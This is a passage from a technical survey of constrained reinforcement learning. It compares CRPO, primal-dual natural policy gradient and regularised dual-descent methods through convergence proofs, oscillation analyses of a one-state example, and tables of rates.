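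In later tests in *Embedding Safety into RL*, PCPO earned less reward than CPO on seven of eight simulated-robot tasks, possibly because of its shorter steps along the constraint. On two of the running tasks, its reward was 1,228 against CPO's 2,824 for the half-cheetah and 1,710 against 3,107 for the ant. Its total excess over the cost limit during training was much lower on both, at 81 against 1,142 and 251 against 1,324. But on three of the four navigation tasks, PCPO's total excess was higher than CPO's. In the CUP experiments, PCPO finished over the limit on four of five tasks, with about three times the permitted cost on one of them.

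Of six algorithms, only CUP finished with an average cost below the limit on all five of those tasks, and it earned the highest reward on four. However, it exceeded the limit on three of four navigation tasks, with a cost of up to 30.8 against a limit of 25. *Embedding Safety into RL* also found that CUP's final policies were unsafe on average, and that CUP and FOCOPS, like other methods that rely on multipliers in practice, earned high rewards but accumulated large violations during training.

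## Guarantees for the average policy: CRPO and the natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Unlike CPO, PCPO and CUP, the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (2020) and CRPO (2021) have proofs that their policies approach the best safe policy at a known rate. For a finite problem, each needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to bring both the reward gap and the constraint violation below $\varepsilon$. However, these guarantees apply to averages over the policies produced in training, and the final policy can still be badly unsafe.

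### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in *CRPO* (2021), has no multiplier. At each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is within a small tolerance $\zeta$ of the limit, that is, at most $d+\zeta$, it takes a step to increase reward, ignoring cost. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce cost, ignoring reward. With several constraints, it reduces the cost for any one that the policy violates. Apart from the tolerance, this is much the same rule as the simple baseline that was competitive with CPO in the experiments described earlier.

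Each step can use any policy optimisation method. The theorem uses the natural policy gradient, which for a tabular softmax policy is the KL-regularised update. If every cost estimate is accurate enough, the output $\pi_{\text{out}}$ satisfies

$$J_r(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}[J_r(\pi_{\text{out}})]\ \le\ \frac{C\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T},\qquad \mathbb{E}[J_c(\pi_{\text{out}})]-d\ \le\ \frac{C'\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T},$$

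where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $C$ and $C'$ do not depend on $T$. The starting policy can be unsafe. Accurate estimates are expensive, though: each update needs roughly $T$ rounds of value learning, so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds in total.

### Counting the reward steps

The proof shows that CRPO cannot spend too many updates reducing cost. With one state, exact costs, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1, a simplified version fits in a few lines. Let $D_t=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$ be the divergence of the best safe policy from the current one. For a cost step, the one-state update from the contraction proof, with normalising factor $Z$, gives

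$$D_t-D_{t+1}=-\eta J_c(\pi^*)-\log Z.$$

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, gives $\log Z\le-\eta J_c(\pi_t)+\eta^2/8$. Therefore

$$D_t-D_{t+1}\ \ge\ \eta\big(J_c(\pi_t)-J_c(\pi^*)\big)-\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

CRPO takes a cost step only when $J_c(\pi_t)>d+\zeta$, and $J_c(\pi^*)\le d$, so each cost step reduces the divergence by more than $\eta\zeta-\eta^2/8$. The same argument for a reward step gives a fall of at least $\eta(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_t))-\eta^2/8$. Suppose that $N$ of the $T$ updates are reward steps. Since the divergence cannot fall by more than $D_0$ in total,

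$$\eta\sum_{\text{reward steps}}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_t)\big)+\eta\zeta\,(T-N)\ \le\ D_0+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

With $\eta=\sqrt{8D_0/T}$ and $\zeta=\sqrt{2D_0/T}$, the right-hand side equals $\eta\zeta T/2$. At least one update must be a reward step, because otherwise the left-hand side would be at least $\eta\zeta T$. If the sum over reward steps is zero or negative, the policies at those steps earn at least the optimal reward on average. If the sum is positive, fewer than half the updates are cost steps. The sum is then at most $\zeta T/2$ and covers more than $T/2$ policies, so their average reward gap is below $\zeta$.

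In the running example with a start at $p=0.9$, $D_0$ is 1.03. About 830 updates are enough for a tolerance of 0.05, and about 20,700 for 0.01. The argument needs a positive tolerance because with $\zeta=0$, cost steps would add nothing to the left-hand side, and the argument could not rule out the algorithm taking them almost all the time. The proof does not use the Slater condition, since it compares every policy with $\pi^*$ and never with a policy that has slack.

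CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from those at which it took a reward step. The reward guarantee holds only on average over this draw. The cost guarantee is stronger because each of these policies had an estimated cost of at most $d+\zeta$, so if the estimates are accurate, any policy drawn is nearly safe. With exact values, one could instead return the one with the highest reward, which is at least the average. The policy from the last update has no such guarantee, because its estimated cost may exceed $d+\zeta$.

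Xu and colleagues extended the theorem to policies represented by a neural network with one hidden layer of width $m$. This adds an error proportional to $m^{-1/8}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving that error requires a network about 256 times as wide.

CRPO was tested on two small control tasks with two constraints each, using TRPO for the policy updates and ten random seeds. One task was to balance a pole on a cart while avoiding certain positions and large pole angles. The other was to swing up a two-link arm, with costs for applying torque in certain situations. CRPO's costs settled almost exactly at their limits, much sooner than those of a primal-dual method, which enforced the constraints too strongly or too weakly for long stretches and earned less reward. The primal-dual method's multiplier started at zero, which probably accounts for some of the delay. The best step size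 for the multiplier was 0.005 on one task and 0.0005 on the other, whereas changing CRPO's tolerance from 0.5 to 10 hardly affected its results on the arm task. However, each run of that task lasts 500 steps, so even a tolerance of 10 is a small fraction of the possible cost.

### Zero duality gap

Primal-dual methods rely on the fact that some price on the cost reproduces the best constrained reward. For a given multiplier, the dual function is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can achieve:

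$$G(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda(J_c(\pi)-d)\big].$$

Since the best safe policy is one of the candidates, $G(\lambda)$ is never below $J_r(\pi^*)$. The duality gap is the smallest value of $G$ minus $J_r(\pi^*)$. In the running example, $G(\lambda)=\max(0,1-\lambda)+0.3\lambda$, which is 1 at $\lambda=0$, 0.3 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.6 at $\lambda=2$. The minimum equals the best safe reward, 0.3, so the gap is zero. If only the deterministic policies $p=0$ and $p=1$ were allowed, $G$ would be the same, but the best safe reward would be 0 and the gap would be 0.3.

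Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for bounded rewards and costs under the Slater condition, even with continuous states and actions. Let $P(d)$ be the best reward achievable under cost limit $d$. Take the best policies for two limits, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and average their occupancy measures with weights $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has this average as its occupancy measure. Its cost is at most $\mu d_1+(1-\mu)d_2$ and its reward is $\mu P(d_1)+(1-\mu)P(d_2)$. Hence

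$$P\big(\mu d_1+(1-\mu)d_2\big)\ \ge\ \mu P(d_1)+(1-\mu)P(d_2),$$

which means that $P$ is concave. A concave function lies below a tangent line at any interior point of its domain, and the Slater condition ensures that the actual limit $d$ is such a point. Call the slope of the tangent $\lambda^*$. Then every policy satisfies

$$J_r(\pi)\ \le\ J_r(\pi^*)+\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Rearranging gives $G(\lambda^*)\le J_r(\pi^*)$, so the gap is zero. The proof fails if only deterministic policies are allowed, because in the running example $P$ would then jump from 0 to 1 at $d=1$.

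Paternain and colleagues also estimated the loss from using a neural network to represent the policy. They state that the loss is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the network can match the action probabilities of any policy in every state, with absolute differences that sum to at most $\epsilon$. For discounted totals the divisor should be $(1-\gamma)^2$, because an error at one step also changes which states the system reaches later. For example, suppose each step earns a reward of 1 until the system falls into a trap, and the constraint never binds. If the network cannot bring the probability of entering the trap below 0.0005 per step, $\epsilon$ is 0.001. With $\gamma=0.99$ the stated bound allows a loss of 0.1, but the network earns at most 95.3 instead of 100. Paternain and colleagues point out that many networks in use cannot match every policy, because they output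 only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution.

This result concerns the optimal value, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says it makes constrained reinforcement learning seem no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from finding the optimal multiplier. Paternain and colleagues analysed an algorithm that repeatedly solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the current multiplier and then adjusts the multiplier. They proved that $G(\lambda)$ gets close to $J_r(\pi^*)$, but this does not make the policy safe. In the running example, an exact solver still returns $p=0$ or $p=1$, however close $\lambda$ is to 1.

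### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

The natural policy gradient primal-dual method avoids solving a full problem for each multiplier. Ding and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and later published an extended analysis. Each round makes one KL-regularised policy update and one multiplier update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\eta\big[A_r^{\pi_t}(s,a)-\lambda_tA_c^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

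$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\lambda_t+\eta_\lambda\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big),\ 0,\ \Lambda\Big),\qquad \Lambda=\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\xi}.$$

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda$. Both updates use the old policy and the old multiplier, so they are simultaneous.

The theorem assumes exact advantages, rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, and the Slater condition with slack $\xi$. With $\eta=2\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ and $\eta_\lambda=2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$, a run that starts from a uniform policy and a multiplier of zero satisfies

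$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_t)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

Unlike the bounds for CRPO, these do not depend on the number of states or actions, but they are still large. With $\gamma=0.99$, where the total discounted reward is at most 100, guaranteeing an average gap of 1 takes 4.9 billion updates.

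For a primal-dual method that takes ordinary gradient steps on the action probabilities instead of natural gradient steps, Ding and colleagues could prove a rate of only $1/T^{1/4}$, with constants that grow with the numbers of states and actions. That theorem also requires a starting policy whose reward is at least that of the best safe policy.

### The regret argument

The proof treats the policy and the multiplier as two players in a repeated game. A player's regret is how much worse it does than if it had made some fixed choice in every round. Each policy update only ensures that $J_r-\lambda_tJ_c$ does not fall, and $\lambda_t$ changes every round, so neither reward nor cost is guaranteed to improve from one policy to the next.

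For the policy, the fixed choice is $\pi^*$. The performance difference identity, together with the fall in divergence from $\pi^*$, gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t\Big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_t)+\lambda_t\big(J_c(\pi_t)-J_c(\pi^*)\big)\Big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{2T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}+\frac{4}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

The last term arises because each multiplier update changes the objective that the policy is optimising. It is proportional to $\eta_\lambda$, and without it the policy's average regret would shrink as $1/T$.

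For the multiplier, the comparison can be with any fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $\Lambda$. Each multiplier update is a gradient step on a straight line, and the standard analysis of such steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t(\lambda-\lambda_t)\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda^2}{4(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}.$$

Write $\bar J_r$ and $\bar J_c$ for the average reward and cost over the $T$ policies. Since $J_c(\pi^*)\le d$, adding the two inequalities removes the changing multiplier $\lambda_t$:

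$$J_r(\pi^*)-\bar J_r+\lambda\,(\bar J_c-d)\ \le\ E(\lambda),$$

where $E(\lambda)$ is the sum of the two right-hand sides and shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the reward bound.

Setting $\lambda=\Lambda$ does not immediately bound the violation, because unsafe policies can earn more than $\pi^*$ and make the reward gap negative. This is where the proof needs a zero duality gap. By averaging occupancy measures, one can find a single policy with reward $\bar J_r$ and cost $\bar J_c$, so the tangent inequality applies to it: its extra reward is at most $\lambda^*(\bar J_c-d)$. Therefore

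$$(\Lambda-\lambda^*)(\bar J_c-d)\ \le\ E(\Lambda).$$

The Slater condition implies that $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, which is half of $\Lambda$. The average violation is therefore at most $2E(\Lambda)/\Lambda$. If the slack is small, $\Lambda$ has to be large, and the multiplier's regret bound grows with $\Lambda^2$. In the running example, reducing the slack from 0.3 to 0.03 makes the violation bound 8.5 times larger, so reaching the same guarantee takes about 72 times as many updates.

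Tightening the limit during training by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ removes the average violation and lowers the reward by order $\varepsilon$. With function approximation, the 2020 analysis had a slower rate for the violation, $1/T^{1/4}$, and Xu and colleagues cited CRPO's faster rate as an advantage. The extended version improves the rate to $1/\sqrt T$, up to an error due to the restricted policy class, and reduces the number of sampled runs needed from order $1/\varepsilon^6$ to $1/\varepsilon^4$.

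Ding and colleagues suggest their analysis also indicates that CPO converges, because a small TRPO step is close to a natural gradient step. However, their proof depends on the multiplier changing in small steps. CPO computes a new multiplier at every update, so the regret bound for the multiplier does not apply.

### Why the final policy can still fail

In the running example, the theorem's step sizes can lead to a very bad final policy. The calculations in the rest of this section are not from the cited papers. With $T=10{,}000$, the policy step size is $2\log 2$, about 1.39, and the multiplier step size is 0.02. Training starts at $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$.

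Within a few updates $p$ is close to 1, and the multiplier then rises by about 0.014 per update. The multiplier passes 1 after about 70 updates, by which time the log-odds of the risky action have reached about 50. The log-odds take about another 70 updates to come back down, while the multiplier climbs to about 2. Then $p$ drops almost to 0. The multiplier now falls by only 0.006 per update, so the policy remains useless for more than 300 updates, until the multiplier is near zero again and the cycle restarts.

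The policy takes the risky action almost every time for about 30% of training and almost never for the other 70%. Its average cost and reward are both close to 0.3, as the theorem requires, but the final policy is likely to be at one extreme. With the prescribed step sizes, each cycle lasts about $4.8\sqrt T$ updates, so a longer run contains more cycles and its averages improve, but the swings do not get smaller.

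### A KL penalty, and the order of the updates

One might expect a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy to dampen these swings. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, tested this on the same one-state problem to motivate a method for language models. They maximised

$$p-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,0.3)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\le0.3,$$

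with $\beta=0.05$ and both step sizes equal to 0.6. The reference policy is already the best safe policy, and the optimal multiplier is 1. Even so, the standard primal-dual updates that they plotted kept oscillating.

Let $x$ be the log-odds of the risky action minus their value at $p=0.3$, and let $y=\lambda-1$. The simultaneous updates are

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\beta)\,x_t-\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta_\lambda\,(p_t-0.3),$$

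with the multiplier kept at or above zero. If the policy is updated first and the multiplier step uses the new policy, $p_t$ in the second equation becomes $p_{t+1}$. The table compares the two orders from a start at $p=0.3$ and $\lambda=0$.

| Updates made | Simultaneous: $p$ | Simultaneous: $\lambda$ | In turn: $p$ | In turn: $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
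| 12 | 0.18 | 2.32 | 0.18 | 1.77 |
| 18 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.01 |

With simultaneous updates, the multiplier returns to zero just as $p$ passes 0.3, and the cycle repeats. Eleven of the first thirty policies, counting the starting one, exceed the limit, but the average cost of all thirty is 0.28. The average stays within the limit because each update raises the multiplier by at least $0.6(p_t-0.3)$. If the multiplier starts and ends at zero, these amounts sum to at most zero.

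A start near the solution does not prevent this. For small $x$, $p-0.3$ is approximately $0.21x$, where $0.21=0.3\times0.7$ is the variance of the cost at the optimum. The simultaneous updates then become linear:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{t+1}\\y_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1-\eta\beta&-\eta\\0.21\,\eta_\lambda&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\y_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of this matrix is

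$$1-\eta\beta+0.21\,\eta\,\eta_\lambda=1-0.03+0.0756\approx1.046.$$

The eigenvalues are a complex pair, so the updates rotate around the solution, and the distance from it grows on average by a factor of $\sqrt{1.046}$, about 1.022, per update. $(p,\lambda)$ therefore spirals outwards, completing a turn every 23 updates and doubling its distance about every 31, until it is too far away for the linear approximation to hold.

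The spiral turns inwards when the determinant is below 1. The policy step size $\eta$ cancels from this condition, which leaves

$$0.21\,\eta_\lambda<\beta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta_\lambda<\frac{0.05}{0.21}\approx0.24.$$

The value of 0.6 in the example is therefore two and a half times too large. For one state and any number of actions, the general condition is that the multiplier step size times the variance of the cost under the optimal policy is less than $\beta$, provided that $\eta\beta$ is not large. Convergence is very slow just below the threshold. With $\eta_\lambda=0.2$, the distance takes almost 290 updates to halve. The condition is local, so it does not guarantee convergence from a distant starting point.

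Li and colleagues explain the oscillation with a simpler game that has no penalty, where simultaneous steps of any size spiral outwards. The same happens here when $\beta=0$, because the determinant is then $1+0.21\,\eta\,\eta_\lambda$. With a penalty, simultaneous updates can converge, but only if the multiplier moves slowly enough.

Updating the policy and the multiplier in turn changes the matrix to

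$$\begin{pmatrix}1-\eta\beta&-\eta\\0.21\,\eta_\lambda(1-\eta\beta)&1-0.21\,\eta\,\eta_\lambda\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $1-\eta\beta=0.97$. The spiral now turns inwards with the same step sizes of 0.6, and the distance to the solution halves about every 46 updates. In the table, $p$ peaks at 0.75 in the first cycle and, when the run continues, at 0.62 in the second. Li and colleagues' general framework measures the constraint on the new policy, which is this stable order, so the oscillation in their plot is what one would expect from simultaneous updates.

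Without a penalty, alternating updates give a determinant of exactly 1, and the policy and multiplier circle without getting closer when they are near the solution. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* adds a penalty on the multiplier to alternating updates and proves that the final policy converges.

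## Guarantees for the final policy: regularised multipliers and dual descent

Researchers have usually proved that the final policy, not just the average over training, ends up close to the best safe one by slightly altering the problem. They add a bonus for randomness, a penalty on large multipliers, or both. Lu and colleagues add both, and their rates are the fastest known for primal-dual methods that do not need every state to be a possible starting state.

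### Dual descent

Dual descent treats the multiplier as the main variable. For the current multiplier $\lambda_t$, it finds the policy $\pi_t$ that maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi)-\lambda_t\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of the policy's entropy and $\tau$ is a small positive weight. The entropy in a state is $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. It equals $\log|A|$ minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the bonus amounts to a KL penalty with the uniform policy as its fixed reference. The algorithm then measures the cost of $\pi_t$ and moves the multiplier:

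$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big((1-\eta_\lambda\mu)\lambda_t+\eta_\lambda\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big),\ 0,\ \Lambda\Big).$$

The weight $\mu$ pulls the multiplier towards zero, and the cap $\Lambda=(2+2\tau\log|A|)/((1-\gamma)\xi)$ comes from the Slater condition with slack $\xi$.

In the one-state problem with limit 0.3, the maximising policy has log-odds $(1-\lambda)/\tau$. The entropy bonus gives each multiplier exactly one best policy, whereas without it every $p$ was equally good at $\lambda=1$. Setting $\lambda=1+0.85\tau$ gives $p=0.3$.

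With $\tau=0.1$, $\mu=0$, $\eta_\lambda=0.4$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, the first seven policies have $p$ = 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.84, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.30. The policy does not swing past the limit because its log-odds depend only on the current multiplier, whereas in the plain primal-dual method they accumulate over all past updates.

All seven of these policies are unsafe, some slightly and some badly, so the method offers no protection during training. At the end, the algorithm solves the policy problem once more at the final multiplier and returns the result. If $\mu=0$, the theorem uses the average multiplier instead of the last one. Unlike averaging policies, this is harmless because the algorithm still returns a single policy.

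### Why the multiplier converges

The dual function $G(\lambda)$ is convex, but without entropy it can have kinks. In the running example, its slope jumps from −0.7 to 0.3 at $\lambda=1$, and a gradient method with a fixed step size would keep stepping back and forth across that point. With entropy, the slope changes gradually and equals $d-J_c(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best policy at $\lambda$.

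Lu and colleagues bound how gradually. Suppose there is one constraint, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the multiplier changes by $\Delta$.

1. The best achievable value of each action, entropy included, changes by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The best policy is a softmax of these values divided by $\tau$, so in any state its action probabilities change by at most $\Delta/(\tau(1-\gamma))$ in total.
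3. Such a change in behaviour alters the expected cost by at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as much.

The slope therefore changes by at most $\ell\Delta$, where $\ell=1/(\tau(1-\gamma)^3)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.01$, $\ell$ is 100,000, which is a very loose bound for simple problems. In the running example with the same $\tau$, the slope changes by at most 25 per unit of $\lambda$.

Smoothness alone gives a slow rate because the dual function can be almost flat around its minimum. Adding $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ makes it strongly convex: its slope now rises by at least $\mu$ per unit of $\lambda$. Write $\hat\lambda$ for the minimiser of the penalised dual function. If the step size is at most $2/(\ell+2\mu)$, a multiplier update with an exact slope is a contraction towards $\hat\lambda$, with factor $1-\eta_\lambda\mu/2$ or smaller. In practice $\pi_t$ is not quite the best response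 to $\lambda_t$, so its cost is off by some $e_t$. Starting from $\lambda_0=0$, the result is

$$|\lambda_T-\hat\lambda|\ \le\ e^{-\eta_\lambda\mu T/2}\,\hat\lambda+\eta_\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(1-\frac{\eta_\lambda\mu}{2}\Big)^{T-t-1}e_t.$$

Early errors fade at the same rate as the starting distance. Without the penalty, the corresponding bound contains the plain average of all the errors, so early errors count as much as later ones.

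### The bias that regularisation adds

An algorithm that converges to $\hat\lambda$ solves a slightly different problem. The entropy bonus can lower the reward by at most $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$. The bonus does not appear in the constraint, so the randomness it encourages cannot by itself violate the constraint.

The penalty on the multiplier does break the limit, by an amount that is known exactly. If $\hat\lambda$ is positive, the penalised slope is zero there, which gives

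$$J_c(\pi_{\hat\lambda})-d=\mu\hat\lambda.$$

In the running example with $\tau=0.1$ and $\mu=0.01$, $\hat\lambda$ is about 1.08 and the policy settles at $p=0.311$. A slightly stricter limit during training can compensate for this.

The bound on the violation is larger when the slack is small, because the multiplier can then be large. With $\gamma=0.9$, two actions and $\tau=\mu=0.01$, the reward loss is at most 0.07 out of a possible 10. The violation is at most 0.2 if the slack is 1, and at most 2 if the slack is 0.1.

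Smaller weights reduce both biases but make the policy more sensitive to estimation errors. In the running example with $\tau=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the multiplier shifts the log-odds by 1, which moves $p$ from 0.3 to 0.14 or 0.54, depending on the error's sign. An error of 0.01 in the estimated difference between the two actions' values has the same effect. The proofs therefore need a much more accurate multiplier than the target error might suggest.

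### Tracking a moving target with one inner update

With more than one state, finding $\pi_t$ takes repeated updates. Lu and colleagues use the natural policy gradient with entropy, which for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 can be written as

$$\pi'(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}\exp\!\big(\alpha\,Q(s,a)/\tau\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the expected total of reward minus $\lambda_t$ times cost, plus the entropy bonuses from later steps. In the standard analysis, the error in these values shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$ per update. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the best factor, $\gamma$, and the theorems for a fixed number of inner updates use this setting. The old policy then enters the formula only through $Q$, so there is no KL penalty to keep successive policies close, and only the slow movement of the multiplier does so.

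Solving the inner problem accurately for every multiplier makes the algorithm slow and awkward to run. But if the multiplier has barely changed, the old policy is nearly optimal for the new multiplier, and a single update may be enough to keep it that way. With one inner update per multiplier, dual descent becomes an ordinary primal-dual method with an entropy bonus and a shrinking multiplier.

To show that one update suffices, Lu and colleagues track the potential

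$$\Phi_t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\big|Q^*_t-Q_t\big|+\frac{\tau}{4}\max_{s,a}\big|\log\pi^*_t-\log\pi_t\big|,$$

where $\pi_t^*$ is the best policy for $\lambda_t$, $Q_t^*$ contains its action values and $Q_t$ those of $\pi_t$. For one constraint and $K$ inner updates, they prove that

$$\Phi_{t+1}\ \le\ \frac{(1+\gamma)\gamma^{K-1}}{2}\Big(\Phi_t+\frac{2\,|\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big).$$

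For $\gamma=0.9$ and $K=1$, the factor in front is 0.95. If we ignore the drift and the largest value error is 1, $\Phi_t$ is at least 10. After one update, the value error is at most 0.9, which contributes 9. The error in the log-probabilities is at most $2/\tau$ times the old value error, which contributes 0.5, for a total of 9.5. Five inner updates would reduce the factor to 0.62.

The last term, the drift, is how far the target moves when the multiplier changes. If the drift stays constant, $\Phi$ settles at no more than 19 times the drift. Changing the multiplier slowly enough therefore keeps the policy as close to its target as desired.

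The step size this argument requires can be very small. With two actions and $\tau=0.01$, converting $\Phi$ into an error in the expected cost multiplies it by up to 80,000. To guarantee a cost error below 0.1, the multiplier could move by only about $3\times10^{-10}$ per update. The convergence rates omit such constants.

A sharper argument applies once the policy is close to its target. Let $L$ be the largest error in the log-probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $L^2/2$, and the shortfall in the regularised objective is proportional to an average of these divergences. One update turns that shortfall into the new log-probability error, which is therefore at most $\gamma L^2/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.01 falls to 0.0009 and then to about 0.000007. The bound guarantees improvement only when $L$ is below $1/9$, so the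 method needs a good starting policy, which can be reached with a number of preliminary updates proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

### Four theorems

Each theorem assumes the Slater condition and, in its basic form, exact action values. The table gives the number of policy updates needed to reduce the reward gap and the violation to order $\varepsilon$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

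| Result in Lu and colleagues | Multiplier penalty | Inner updates per multiplier step | Rate | For $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | No | Order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 10,000 |
| Theorem 2 | Yes | Order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |
| Theorem 3 | Yes | 1 | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 100,000 |
| Theorem 4 | Yes | 1, from a good start | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 3,200 |
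| Theorem 4 | Yes | 2, from a good start | $1/\varepsilon^{2.75}$ | 560 |

In general, Theorem 4 gives $1/\varepsilon^{2+3/2^K}$ for $K$ inner updates, which approaches the rate of Theorem 2 as $K$ grows.

The exponents for the penalised versions follow from the step size. Both weights must be of order $\varepsilon$ to keep the bias small, so the multiplier takes roughly $1/(\eta_\lambda\varepsilon)$ updates to converge.

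- When the inner problem is solved accurately, smoothness allows $\eta_\lambda$ to be of order $\varepsilon$, which gives $1/\varepsilon^2$.
- With one inner update, the lagging policy leaves the multiplier off by order $\eta_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$. The policy's sensitivity multiplies this by another $1/\varepsilon$. Keeping the result below $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta_\lambda$ of order $\varepsilon^4$, hence $1/\varepsilon^5$.
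- From a good start, the squared error replaces the linear one, and $\eta_\lambda$ can be as large as $\varepsilon^{2.5}$.

Under the average-iterate theorem, the natural policy gradient primal-dual method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. A guarantee for a single policy rather than the average, still with one policy update per multiplier step, therefore requires about 30 times as many updates at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1,000 times as many at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

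### Earlier last-iterate results

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021) had already shown in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* that entropy regularisation makes the dual function smooth. They minimised it with an accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum to each step. After $T$ multiplier updates, both the optimality gap and the violation in the entropy-regularised problem are of order $1/T$. This gives a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the original problem, which Theorem 2 matches using ordinary gradient steps.

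Ding and colleagues, in their last-iterate paper, used the same two kinds of regularisation in a method that updates the policy and multiplier simultaneously. The distance to the regularised solution, measured by a KL divergence plus half the squared error in the multiplier, shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\eta\tau}$ per update down to a floor of order $\eta/\tau$. To keep both the floor and the bias small, they set $\tau$ to order $\varepsilon^2$ and $\eta$ to order $\varepsilon^4$, so the method needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ updates. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a bound of the same form for problems with a fixed number of steps.

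*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* regularises only the multiplier. For a penalty weight $\omega$, the best multiplier is then the violation divided by $\omega$. Substituting it back turns the problem into maximising

$$J_r(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\omega}\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big)^2,$$

a classic quadratic penalty. In the running example the maximum is at $p=0.3+\omega$. The convergence proof covers several constraints and continuous states and actions, but it assumes gradient domination, meaning that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal objective. The method can also switch off the policy's randomness after training, and under further assumptions the result approaches the best deterministic policy. In a problem like the running example, that policy earns nothing.

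The rates below come mostly from a comparison by Lu and colleagues, who expressed them all in policy-gradient evaluations. The table also includes two results that rely on optimistic updates, one from *ReLOAD* (2023).

| Source | Rate | For $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | Coverage; accurate inner solutions |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 1 million | One constraint; a minimum probability for every action |
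| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | 5 | Coverage; one constraint; unique optimal state visits |
| *ReLOAD* | None given | – | Small enough step size |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 10 billion | Fixed number of steps per run |
| *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | Coverage; gradient domination; constants may be unbounded |
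| Lu and colleagues, one inner update | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 3,200 | A good starting policy |

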